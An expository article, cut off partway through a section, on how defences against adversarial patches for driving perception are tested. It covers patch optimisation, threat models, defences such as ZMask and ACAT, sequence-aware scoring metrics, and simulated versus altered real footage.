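# Testing defences against adversarial attacks on video perception: simulated scenes, altered driving footage and the real road

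## Video perception, adversarial patches and defences

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a computer-vision model err when it is in view. A patch on a table next to a banana can make an image classifier report a toaster, and one on a simulated roadside billboard can make a self-driving car's software mislabel the street around it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) pointed out in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* that earlier work had concentrated on single images.

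Cars and robots work from video. Over a few seconds of driving, a billboard grows from a speck to a large panel, is seen at an increasingly oblique angle and leaves the picture. The software has a fraction of a second to process each frame. A test on one photograph reproduces neither these changes nor the time limit. Researchers therefore test defences on attacked video, which they produce in different ways. Some build the whole scene in a simulator, others digitally insert a patch into footage of real streets, and a few print the patch and film it from a moving vehicle.

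### What the software computes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, pavement, car or person. Object detection returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score; a 3D detector also places the boxes in the space around the vehicle. Tracking gives each object an identity and carries it from frame to frame, even when the object is briefly hidden, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) counted 49,418 such occlusions in the tracking data of *BDD100K*, a large collection of American driving videos, or about one for every 3.5 tracked objects.

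A vehicle acts on these outputs, usually without anyone checking them first. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the driving simulator of that name, describes a simple system that shows this dependence. A segmentation network estimates where the lane and obstacles are, a rule-based planner turns the estimate into waypoints, and a controller steers and brakes to follow them. The planner has no detailed map, so if the network labels a pedestrian as road, no later step corrects the error. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of attacks and defences, that planning and sensor fusion can amplify such an error.

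### How a system uses several frames

In the simplest arrangement, the detector processes each frame separately, and a separate tracker links the new boxes to objects it is already tracking. Trackers commonly keep a track through a few missed detections, so a patch that hides a pedestrian in one frame out of ten may do little harm. The tracker will drop her if the patch hides her for many consecutive frames.

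Other systems fuse features across frames, combining the network's internal representation of the current images with those of earlier images before producing any output. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give the example of BEVFormer, which merges several camera views over space and time into one 3D description of the scene. Fusion may let the network recover an object that was visible half a second ago and that a patch now hides. It may also prolong the patch's effect, because corrupted features can persist for a while after the patch has left the view. Convention partly determines how much of the past a system may use. Under the rules of *nuScenes*, another driving dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a detector may use the last half second of sensor data and a tracker may use everything since the scene began.

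A defence can also keep a memory across frames while the vision model processes each frame separately. Rossolini and colleagues' Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing (ACAT) works this way. An existing single-frame method first finds the patch and supplies a mask, a map of the pixels to suppress. ACAT then records which channels in an early layer of the network respond unusually strongly inside the masked area. On the next frame, it gives those channels more weight, which makes the patch stand out, and suppresses the patch's features before they spread to deeper layers. ACAT updates this record with every frame until the mask shrinks below a set number of pixels, then discards the record and returns to the single-frame method.

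### How an attacker makes a patch

Early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), who introduced the toaster patch in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide the change. They replaced one region of the image completely and optimised that region to work in any scene, so the attacker need not know in advance what else the camera will record.

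Their method was a variant of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues had introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In the notation of Rossolini and colleagues, the attacker looks for the patch

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;\gamma\sim\Gamma}\;\big[\,L_{adv}\big(f(x+\gamma(\delta)),\,y_{adv}\big)\,\big]$$

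Here $x$ is an image from a training set $X$, and $\gamma$ is a random transformation from a set $\Gamma$ that covers position, size, rotation and often brightness. $x+\gamma(\delta)$ is the image with the transformed patch laid over it, $f$ is the vision model, and $y_{adv}$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $L_{adv}$ is low when the model's output is close to $y_{adv}$. Brown and colleagues maximised the expected log-probability of the class "toaster", which is the same objective with the sign reversed.

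The attacker draws a batch of images and transformations, lays the patch over each image, runs the model and computes how a small change to each pixel of the patch would change the loss. The attacker then adjusts the patch and repeats these steps many times. Most attackers add further terms to the loss. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and a "non-printability score", which discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

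The choice of $\Gamma$ limits what the attacker can expect from the patch. Brown and colleagues published a printable sticker and advised readers to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. A more important limit for video is that the objective averages over separate images, with no term linking one frame to the next. A patch that fools the model in half of all frames gets the same average whether the failures alternate with correct outputs or fill the last two seconds before a junction. A tracker or a braking car would respond very differently in those two cases.

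### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it mistake the patch for an object that is not there. An attacker targeting segmentation tries to change the classes assigned to pixels, possibly well outside the patch.

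An attacker's options depend on whether the attack is digital or physical. A digital attacker alters pixels after the camera has recorded them. Rossolini and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for a vehicle, because somebody who can rewrite frames inside the car's computer has probably also gained access to components that are easier to sabotage, and has little need to fool a neural network. A physical attacker doesn't need access to the computer, only a poster or a sticker on a sign where the car's camera will record it. Work on vehicles therefore usually assumes a placed object.

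Attackers have less control over a physical attack than a digital one. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps that a digital attack skips. The first is manufacture, which turns the pattern into an object and can lose detail if the printer is coarse or the paper is poor. The second is re-sampling, which turns the object back into pixels that are distorted by light, weather, blur, distance, viewing angle and camera quality. Faint perturbations tend not to survive both steps, so physical attackers mostly use bold, patch-like textures. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also lists attacks that use clothing, projected light and sound.

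A printed patch does not change once it is in place. Yuan and Zhang explicitly assume that the attacker cannot adjust the pattern as the camera approaches, so one fixed design has to work from whatever views the camera gets along the road. Every frame of an attacked video should therefore show the same object in the same physical location. An electronic display could change its pattern over time, but that is a different and more demanding attack.

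Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute exact gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks the model but can estimate gradients by sending it many queries, a technique included in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for such tests. A black-box attacker can also optimise the patch on other models and hope that it transfers; Brown and colleagues trained one patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth. Researchers use the two labels loosely, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out, so a careful study states exactly what its attacker has.

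The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence. A study can call an attack white-box because the attacker has every weight of the segmentation network, even if the attacker optimised the patch against that network alone and ignored the defence. An attacker who is unaware of the defence is a very weak opponent. According to *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", and even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is running. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the model and defence together. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes adaptive attacks as a basic requirement and specifies that they must have access to the full defence from end to end. For a defence with memory, this should mean optimising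 the patch over sequences of frames, since the defence's behaviour at one frame depends on what it stored at earlier ones.

### What defences do

Some defences filter the image. Local gradients smoothing (LGS), a widely used baseline, smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches contain more of this texture than ordinary scenery. It takes little compute and works without first determining whether an attack is present. But real streets also contain fine texture, and the assumption is less reliable when an attacker penalises roughness while optimising the patch.

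A larger group of defences finds the patch and masks it. The search may rely on a second network trained to outline or box patches, on a generative model that has learned what clean images look like, or on unusually strong activations inside the vision model itself. The vision model then runs on the rest of the image. These defences take extra computing time, either for the additional network or for a second pass through the original one. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image for PAD, an otherwise strong method in this group, while a camera running at 12 frames per second delivers a new image every 83 milliseconds. Some methods only flag an attack so that the system can reject the frame. That may be acceptable for a door camera, but a car that rejects every frame containing a certain billboard has no usable images from that camera until the billboard is out of view.

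A defence for video can also check temporal consistency, the expectation that objects and model outputs change only gradually between nearby frames, and raise an alarm when they do not. For example, a van that the detector has boxed in thirty successive frames should not vanish in the next. The check works best against attacks that flicker. It can miss a patch that causes the same error from the moment it comes into view, because the error is consistent across frames and a printed patch on a wall is as stable as any other object in the street. ACAT instead uses earlier frames to find a patch again after another method has detected it.

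The remaining approach changes the model or its training, for instance by including attacked images in the training data. This suits a vehicle because it adds little or no computation per frame. However, much of this research addressed faint perturbations spread over the whole image, and Brown and colleagues cautioned that defences against those may not protect against a large change in one place.

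Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee rather than a test result. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides one for image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues note that such guarantees depend on strict assumptions, including a limit on the size and number of patches. As a car approaches a billboard carrying a patch, the patch may fill a small part of the picture in one frame and far more two seconds later, so a guarantee can stop applying partway through a video.

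### Where attacked video comes from

CARLA is an open-source urban driving simulator, built on the Unreal game engine, in which the user sets the streets, traffic, weather and light. For any frame, it supplies the true class and depth of every pixel and the exact position and bounding box of every moving object.

Recorded footage shows real streets through real cameras but has far fewer labels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes footage from 50 cities, mostly German, with 5,000 images labelled in fine detail at the pixel level and another 20,000 labelled coarsely. Each finely labelled image is the 20th frame of a 30-frame snippet whose other frames have no such labels. BDD100K holds 100,000 videos of 40 seconds at 30 frames per second. Its annotators labelled one frame per video for the image tasks, or one in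 1,200, and drew tracking boxes five times per second in 2,000 of the videos. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, filmed by six cameras at 12 frames per second, with 3D boxes on two frames per second. Most frames of real video therefore have no recorded correct answer, and a researcher measuring an attack's effect on those frames needs a substitute for one.

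One way to add a patch to recorded footage is to paste it digitally over the pixels. Unless the researcher models these effects separately, street shadows won't fall on the patch, a passing van won't cover it, and it won't follow the slant of the wall behind it. Yuan and Zhang observe that a pasted patch can still appear face-on where a real poster would appear at an angle or too small to work.

To composite a patch into simulator images, the simulator renders the scene with a plain placeholder, typically a green rectangle, and software then locates its corners and overlays the pattern. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) report in *ALLUDE* that an error of a couple of pixels in the corners can drastically change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, which does not happen with a real poster. They argue that this makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are.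 However, a defence that checks consistency over time could well look stronger than it is, because the artificial flicker is a clue that a real patch would not provide.

A rendered patch is a texture on a surface inside the simulator, so the engine computes its light, shadows and occlusion along with those of the rest of the scene. Researchers have often avoided this option because Unreal Engine does not propagate gradients from the finished image back to the texture. An attacker therefore cannot apply the EOT procedure directly and has to optimise the patch through some approximation of the renderer.

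Even with a faithfully rendered patch, a test's result can depend on whether the system controls the vehicle. In an open-loop test the frames are fixed in advance, so a car that overlooks a pedestrian still follows the recorded route. In a closed-loop test the system drives, and its mistakes change the frames that follow. A defence might score well in one setting and badly in the other, and either score might depend on a patch that could not be printed or an attacker who did not know about the defence. A benchmark has to show whether the defence would keep a moving vehicle's perception working against an object that somebody could really place.

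## How to score a defence on a sequence

A score that averages over frames cannot distinguish scattered misses that are only a nuisance from a run of misses that could lead to a collision. For example, a camera might record a pedestrian for 100 frames at 30 frames per second, with the detector missing her in 20 of them under attack. The miss rate is 20% whether the misses fall on every fifth frame or on frames 41 to 60. In the first case, the detector never loses her for more than a thirtieth of a second, but in the second it loses her for two thirds of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres.

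### Scattered and consecutive failures

How much a gap in detections matters depends on the software that receives them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more in a row lead to a crash. Even twenty misses would never reach the tracker's limit if they were evenly spread.

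Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a driving simulator to test the effect of gaps in detection. They bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave its planner the true positions of other road users with chosen errors added. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while a random process switched that vehicle between detected and undetected. This let the researchers vary the share of frames with a detection separately from the typical length of a gap. Raising the share prevented more collisions only until it reached about 75%. Gap length had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when detections were infrequent.

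A planner can also fail when there are no long gaps in detection. In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road and the planner received a detection in every frame but lost the pedestrian's identity at random. As the chance of a loss approached one half per frame, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The planner needs a stable track to respond to an obstacle on a crossing path, but only needs an obstacle already in the car's lane to be present in the data.

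Some safety calculations, such as those in *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), treat frames as independent, so the wait for a successful detection depends only on recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. With a recall of 80%, the average wait is 1.25 frames, and the chance of missing 20 given frames in a row is $0.2^{20}$, or about one in 100 trillion. A patch that stays in view makes such a run plausible, because the same patch can cause the detector to fail in all 20 frames.

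Memory elsewhere in the vehicle can also reverse the importance of a run. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of four commercial car models remembered a detected sign until the car had passed it. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed during the whole approach, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. The researchers divide the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's average per-frame success in segment $j$, the success rates for the whole system are, before an adjustment for coarser measurements,

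$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. With five segments and 50% success in each, a hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. For one published sticker attack on stop signs, Wang and colleagues measured an average success of 56.8% over the last 30 metres, but a SysHA of only 6.6%, because the attack mostly failed at close range. Multiplying the rates treats the segments as independent. If a patch that works in one segment is likely to work in the next, the true hiding rate is higher than SysHA.

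A defence for a sign reader may therefore need to work for only one second, while a defence for a pedestrian detector must prevent long failures. A useful test reports the longest run of failures in seconds, the number of runs that exceed the tracker's tolerance, and where the failures happened. *The missing link* (2021) presents a method for arguing that a perception component is safe. The method uses patterns of errors because missing a vehicle close by may be hazardous, while the same miss far away may be harmless.

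### What the usual scores measure

For segmentation, the usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_c$ the number of true pixels it misses. With $C$ classes,

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

Large objects dominate this sum. If a video has a million pedestrian pixels and the network's only mistake is to label a distant pedestrian of 2,400 pixels per frame as road for 20 frames, the pedestrian score falls from 1 to 0.952. The mean over 19 classes falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

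Mask-IoU applies the same ratio to the region $\hat M$ that a defence marks as the patch and the region $M$ that the patch really covers:

$$\text{Mask-IoU}=\frac{|\hat M\cap M|}{|\hat M\cup M|}$$

A high value shows that the defence found the patch, but the vision model's output may still be wrong. The mask may also hide a pedestrian standing in front of the patch, and a network that fuses frames may still carry corrupted features from before the mask appeared. The same masking error also lowers the ratio more for distant patches, because they take up fewer pixels. A mask that extends one pixel too far on every side scores 0.96 on a patch 100 pixels wide and 0.69 on a patch ten pixels wide. On a clean frame $M$ is empty, so any mask scores zero, and correctly masking nothing gives zero divided by zero. False alarms therefore need a separate measure.

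For detection, a benchmark ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve, and mAP is its mean over $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\int_0^1 \max_{r'\ge r}\mathrm{Pr}(r')\,dr,\qquad \mathrm{mAP}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{AP}_c$$

Here $\mathrm{Pr}(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. For mAP@50, a box is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Shuffling the frames of a video doesn't change its mAP. Mao, Yang and Dally point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) that a detector which finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears gets the same mAP as one that finds it in alternate frames.

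AP also cannot simply serve as a failure label for each frame. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a per-frame version mixes missed objects, false detections, confidence ranking and geometric accuracy. The study instead defines failure by the geometric error of predicted lanes within 25 metres of the car, but it leaves out frames in which no predicted lane matches a real one. In a test of hiding attacks, the same exclusion would discard the worst frames.

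Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) takes identity into account. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, first match predicted boxes to true ones at an overlap threshold $\alpha$, then combine a detection score with an association score:

$$\mathrm{DetA}_\alpha=\frac{|TP|}{|TP|+|FN|+|FP|},\qquad \mathrm{AssA}_\alpha=\frac{1}{|TP|}\sum_{c\in TP}\frac{|TPA(c)|}{|TPA(c)|+|FNA(c)|+|FPA(c)|}$$

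$$\mathrm{HOTA}_\alpha=\sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}_\alpha\cdot \mathrm{AssA}_\alpha}$$

For a matched box $c$, $TPA(c)$ contains the matches with the same true identity and the same predicted identity as $c$. $FNA(c)$ contains the object's other appearances, which the tracker missed or gave a different identity. $FPA(c)$ contains the other boxes that the tracker gave the same identity but that belong to a different object or to none. The final score averages $\mathrm{HOTA}_\alpha$ over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

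Even HOTA gives both versions of the pedestrian example the same score if the tracker recovers her identity after each gap. With one object and one track, the formula reduces to the fraction of correct frames, which is 0.80 here. The score falls only if the tracker gives her a new identity after frame 60. Each matched box then shares its identity with 40 of her 100 appearances, so AssA is 0.40 and HOTA is about 0.57.

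Luiten and colleagues acknowledge that HOTA does not penalise fragmented tracks and offer a variant that does. In this example, the variant scores twenty short interruptions as worse than one long one because they break the track into more pieces, although the long one is worse for a driver.

| Score | 20 scattered misses | 20 consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 20% | 20% |
| HOTA, identity kept | 0.80 | 0.80 |
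| Fragmentation-aware HOTA, identity kept | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Longest gap at 30 frames per second | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |

HOTA also scores each association using later frames, which a moving car does not yet have. Luiten and colleagues propose an online version that uses only current and earlier frames.

### What happens without an attack

Attack success rate is the share of frames, or of objects, on which the attacker's intended error occurs. It overstates the attack's effect when the detector would have failed anyway. Suppose a detector misses a distant cyclist in 40 of 100 frames with no patch in the scene, in 50 with a random pattern on the billboard and in 55 with the optimised patch. A paper could report a success rate of 55%, although the optimisation accounts for only five percentage points. The random pattern has to match the patch in size and position, so that it covers the same background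 and adds a similar amount of clutter.

Every test needs three conditions (no patch, a random pattern and an optimised patch), each run with the defence on and off. Wang and colleagues account for the no-patch condition in their score by counting only the distances at which the model detects the sign when it is not under attack. Success also varies with the detector, the surroundings and the camera's path, and Phute and colleagues use simulation to isolate these effects.

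The benign baseline matters all the more in video because models flicker without any attack. Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues, in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2021), took one anchor frame from each of 3,139 videos, together with up to ten frames on either side, or about a third of a second each way. Human reviewers removed neighbours that looked noticeably different or had the wrong label. The researchers then scored each model by its worst result in the group:

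$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}k}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\in N_k(a_i)} L_{0/1}\big(f(b),y_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is an anchor frame with label $y_i$, $N_k(a_i)$ is the set of similar frames within $k$ positions of it, and $L_{0/1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best classifiers trained on public data lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on one set of videos and 8 on the other. The median losses across all classifiers tested were 16 and 10 points. Three object detectors lost between 12 and 16 points of mAP.

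Without a benign baseline, a researcher who scored a patch by its worst frame could attribute much of this ordinary flicker to the patch. The worst-frame score also has the opposite fault to an average, because it counts one bad frame in twenty as heavily as twenty bad frames, although a tracker would bridge the single miss.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), Yi, Yang and colleagues tested how ordinary damage to video affects models that classify whole clips. They used six spatial corruptions, which depend on a single frame (shot noise, rain, fog, and changes to contrast, brightness and saturation), and six temporal ones, which arise over several frames (motion blur, two kinds of compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate). They applied each at five levels of severity and reported mean accuracy under corruption, both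 on its own and divided by accuracy on clean video.

On clips from Kinetics, where single frames often reveal the action, the eight models kept 68 to 83% of their clean accuracy under spatial corruption and 84 to 91% under temporal corruption. On clips from SSV2, where the order of events matters more, they kept 79 to 85% under temporal corruption. A single robustness figure would have hidden this difference. A defence that relies on temporal consistency also needs separate results for lost packets and changed frame rates, since these can disturb the signal it uses.

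Both studies also show why a small drop in accuracy is not enough to establish robustness. Shankar and colleagues trained a network on its worst neighbouring frames and cut the gap from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but its overall accuracy collapsed. A network that Yi and colleagues trained on fog kept 100.5% of its clean accuracy under corruption, because its clean accuracy was only 41.6%, compared with 78.9% for the same network trained on clean clips. A defence can likewise look robust by making the model equally poor with and without a patch.

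These 2021 benchmarks contain no patches and do not model how a vehicle uses the output. More recent work includes the vehicle in the score. Examples are the sign memory that Wang and colleagues model and the tracker limit in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*.

### Counting videos instead of frames

A thousand frames sound like a large sample, but neighbouring frames show almost the same street, patch and light. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect. If each video contributes $m$ frames, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video, then

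$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{deff}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. Take ten videos of 100 frames each, with $\rho=0.5$. The design effect is 50.5, and the 1,000 frames are worth about 20. For a measured miss rate of 20%, the usual 95% margin of error grows from about 2.5 percentage points to about 18. A defence that reduced the miss rate to 12% in such a test might have done nothing, unless a comparison of the same videos with and without the defence showed a consistent gain.

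Making the videos longer adds little to the effective sample size, which approaches the number of videos divided by $\rho$ as $m$ grows. In this example, ten videos can never provide the equivalent of more than 20 independent frames. Filming on more streets raises that limit. Shankar and colleagues avoided correlation between frames of the same video by using one anchor frame per video, so their confidence intervals are based on 1,109 videos in one set and 2,030 in the other.

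The formula assumes the same correlation between any two frames of a video, but the correlation usually weakens as the frames get further apart. A safer method is to resample whole videos with replacement, recompute the score each time and use the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Results can also be clustered by patch. If every video contains the same patch pattern, adding videos improves the estimate for that pattern but provides little evidence about others an attacker might print.

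### From false alarms per frame to alarms per hour

Suppose a defence wrongly reports a patch in one clean frame out of 1,000. At 30 frames per second a camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so the defence raises a false alarm on 108 of them. Whether an alarm deserves trust then depends on how often attacks occur. If $\pi$ is the share of frames with a patch, $d$ the share of those that the defence flags, and $a$ the false-alarm rate on clean frames, the probability that a flagged frame really contains a patch is

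$$P(\text{patch}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

If a car meets one patch in 1,000 hours of driving, the patch stays in view for five seconds and the defence flags 95% of those frames, then the defence will flag about 143 attacked frames and 108,000 clean ones. Only one flagged frame in 760 will contain a patch. This attack rate is invented, but any realistic rate for ordinary traffic is surely low. A test set in which half the frames carry a patch makes the defence look far better.

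Alarms also come in bursts. If a false alarm lasts ten frames on average, the 108 flagged frames amount to about 11 separate alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged frames in a row will remove isolated errors but not repeated ones, and will delay each alarm by two further frames. A striped awning that resembles a patch in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so three errors in a row will be more common than the one in a billion frames expected if errors were independent.

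Researchers therefore have to count false alarms on long stretches of clean video. If a defence raises none in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about $3/T$ per hour, assuming that alarms arise independently. The 1,000 scenes of nuScenes total 5.6 hours, so a defence that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of about one every two hours. With no false alarms in the 1,100 hours of BDD100K, the limit would be one in about 370 hours. If a defence masks what it detects, each false alarm removes part of a real street from the video, yet average performance on clean video may barely fall.

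### Delay as part of the score

Mao and colleagues measure a detector's delay as the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, capped at 30. This does not include the time a computer needs to process a frame. A detector could shorten the delay by reporting objects everywhere, so they compare detectors at fixed ratios of false detections to real objects. When they suppressed the first five detections of every object, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

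A delay measured in frames still has to be converted to seconds. *CaTDet* (2018), which introduced an earlier delay score, notes that its measure ignores the frame rate. Nine frames last 0.3 seconds at 30 frames per second and 0.75 seconds at 12. A car at 50 km/h travels more than six metres in the extra 0.45 seconds.

Processing time matters because the street changes while the computer works. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, compare the true scene at each moment with the latest output that the system has finished by then:

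$$L_{\text{streaming}}=L\big(\{(y_i,\hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big)$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is the true scene at time $t_i$, $\hat y_{\varphi(t_i)}$ is the most recent finished output, and $L$ can be any ordinary single-frame score. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes a slow detector whose output for the first frame is scored against the true scene in the third, while the second frame gets no result of its own. Li and colleagues found that this rule reduced a detector's AP from 38.0 to 6.2. Better scheduling, tracking and forecasts of object movement raised it to 17.8, and simulating unlimited computing power brought it only to 20.3. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) confirmed that this kind of scoring also applies to tracking, and *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended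 it to camera-based 3D detection on nuScenes.

The score should account for the time a defence takes to run. On clean video, an extra network that doesn't affect offline performance can still lower the streaming score, because each output arrives later. The result depends on the hardware, so defences need to be compared on the same computer, preferably one that would fit in a car.

Scoring a defence at every moment requires correct labels for every frame, which most driving datasets lack. Li and colleagues drew boxes on their videos at 30 frames per second, then tested whether the output of a slow, accurate model run offline could replace them. Scores computed with the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.9925. When a patch is pasted into footage, a researcher can run the offline model before inserting it, so the attack cannot corrupt the labels. When a printed patch is placed on a real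 street, the camera never records the same frame without it, so the labels have to come from people or from a separate drive without the patch.

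## One defence tested both ways: simulated billboards and altered Cityscapes video

Real driving video mostly lacks labels, and labelled simulator images are often unconnected views rather than video. Rossolini and colleagues found no complete benchmark of attacked video for testing ACAT, their defence for frame sequences, so they ran two partial tests. One used labelled simulator images of streets with an adversarial billboard, seen from random viewpoints. The other used consecutive but unlabelled frames of real Cityscapes video with a patch pasted into them.

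### ZMask, the single-frame method underneath

The researchers took ACAT's starting masks from ZMask, a defence for single images that Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2023) had introduced in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*. ZMask looks for over-activation, meaning values inside the network that are much higher than ordinary images produce. For each channel $c$ of a layer, it stores the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the activations on clean images. It then measures how far each new activation $h_c(p)$, at position $p$, lies from normal:

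$$z_c(p)=\frac{h_c(p)-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

An isolated high value is usually harmless, so ZMask averages these scores over large windows and then over smaller ones, producing a heatmap of the image that keeps broad regions of high activation and removes single peaks. It makes one heatmap from early layers and another that also uses deep layers. Early layers give a sharp outline but also respond to harmless objects, while deep layers separate patches from harmless objects more reliably but blur the outline. ZMask combines the two heatmaps and masks the regions that stand out in both if their average strength exceeds a set limit.

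This procedure takes two passes through the network because by the time the deep layers reveal the patch, its effect has already spread through the features. The second pass runs on the masked image.

ZMask worked well on still images from Cityscapes. Rossolini's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), reports results for BiSeNet, a segmentation network built for speed. A pasted patch of 600 by 300 pixels cut BiSeNet's mIoU from 0.687 to 0.220, and ZMask raised it to 0.621. LGS, a smoothing filter and the other baseline, raised it to 0.320. Without an attack, ZMask lowered the score by 0.003.

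### How ACAT carries a patch's signature forward

ACAT needs both of ZMask's passes only on the frame where it starts. It uses the mask from that frame to compute a weight for every channel in one early layer. It takes the channel's mean activation inside the masked area $P_t$, subtracts the mean outside it, sets negative differences to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. If $N$ stands for these last two operations, the weight for the next frame is

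$$w_{t+1,c}=N\!\left(\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}h_{t,c}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\bar P_t|}\sum_{p\in \bar P_t}h_{t,c}(p)\right)$$

where $\bar P_t$ is the rest of the picture. The researchers call the sequence of weights the adversarial trace. On the next frame, the network runs only as far as the chosen layer, and ACAT computes a heatmap from the weighted channels:

$$H_t(p)=\sum_c (w_{t,c})^{\tau}\,h_{t,c}(p)$$

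They set $\tau=2$, which reduces the influence of channels with small weights.

In an invented example, three channels have mean activations of 9, 4 and 2 on the patch and 1, 3 and 5 elsewhere. A plain sum gives 15 on the patch and 9 elsewhere, a ratio of 1.7. The differences are 8, 1 and −3, so the weights become 1, 0.125 and 0. Squaring these weights gives weighted sums of about 9.06 on the patch and 1.05 elsewhere, a ratio of almost nine.

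ACAT smooths the heatmap, marks everything above a threshold as patch, and sets the corresponding features to zero before the network finishes the same pass. The threshold changes with each frame because the weights change the heatmap's scale. It is meant to be slightly above the highest value outside the patch, ignoring a narrow border that the patch may have affected. (The printed formula instead takes the maximum inside the widened patch area, which would leave little or none of the patch above the threshold, so this is probably a notation error.) Finally, ACAT recomputes the weights from the new mask before the next frame.

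The trace doesn't record the patch's position, and ACAT searches the whole feature map every time, so it could still find a patch that jumped from one side of the picture to the other. ACAT is more likely to miss a patch that starts to excite different channels, which strong glare or a steep viewing angle might cause.

ACAT resets when the mask becomes too small, and in the published pseudocode the frame that triggers the reset goes through the network unmasked. The check considers only the mask's size. If ZMask starts by marking a shop window, and the window's channels keep producing a large enough region, nothing in the procedure will correct the error. ZMask doesn't run while a trace exists, so a second patch that comes into view is masked only if it excites similar channels.

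### Nine billboards in a simulated town

For the labelled test, Rossolini and colleagues used scenes from CARLA-GeAR, a tool some of them had built on the CARLA simulator. The configuration file for a dataset fixes the position of a billboard in the town. The tool then repeatedly places the car and its camera at random within set distances of the billboard, adds random traffic and pedestrians, and saves an image with its labels (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024, *CARLA-GEAR*).

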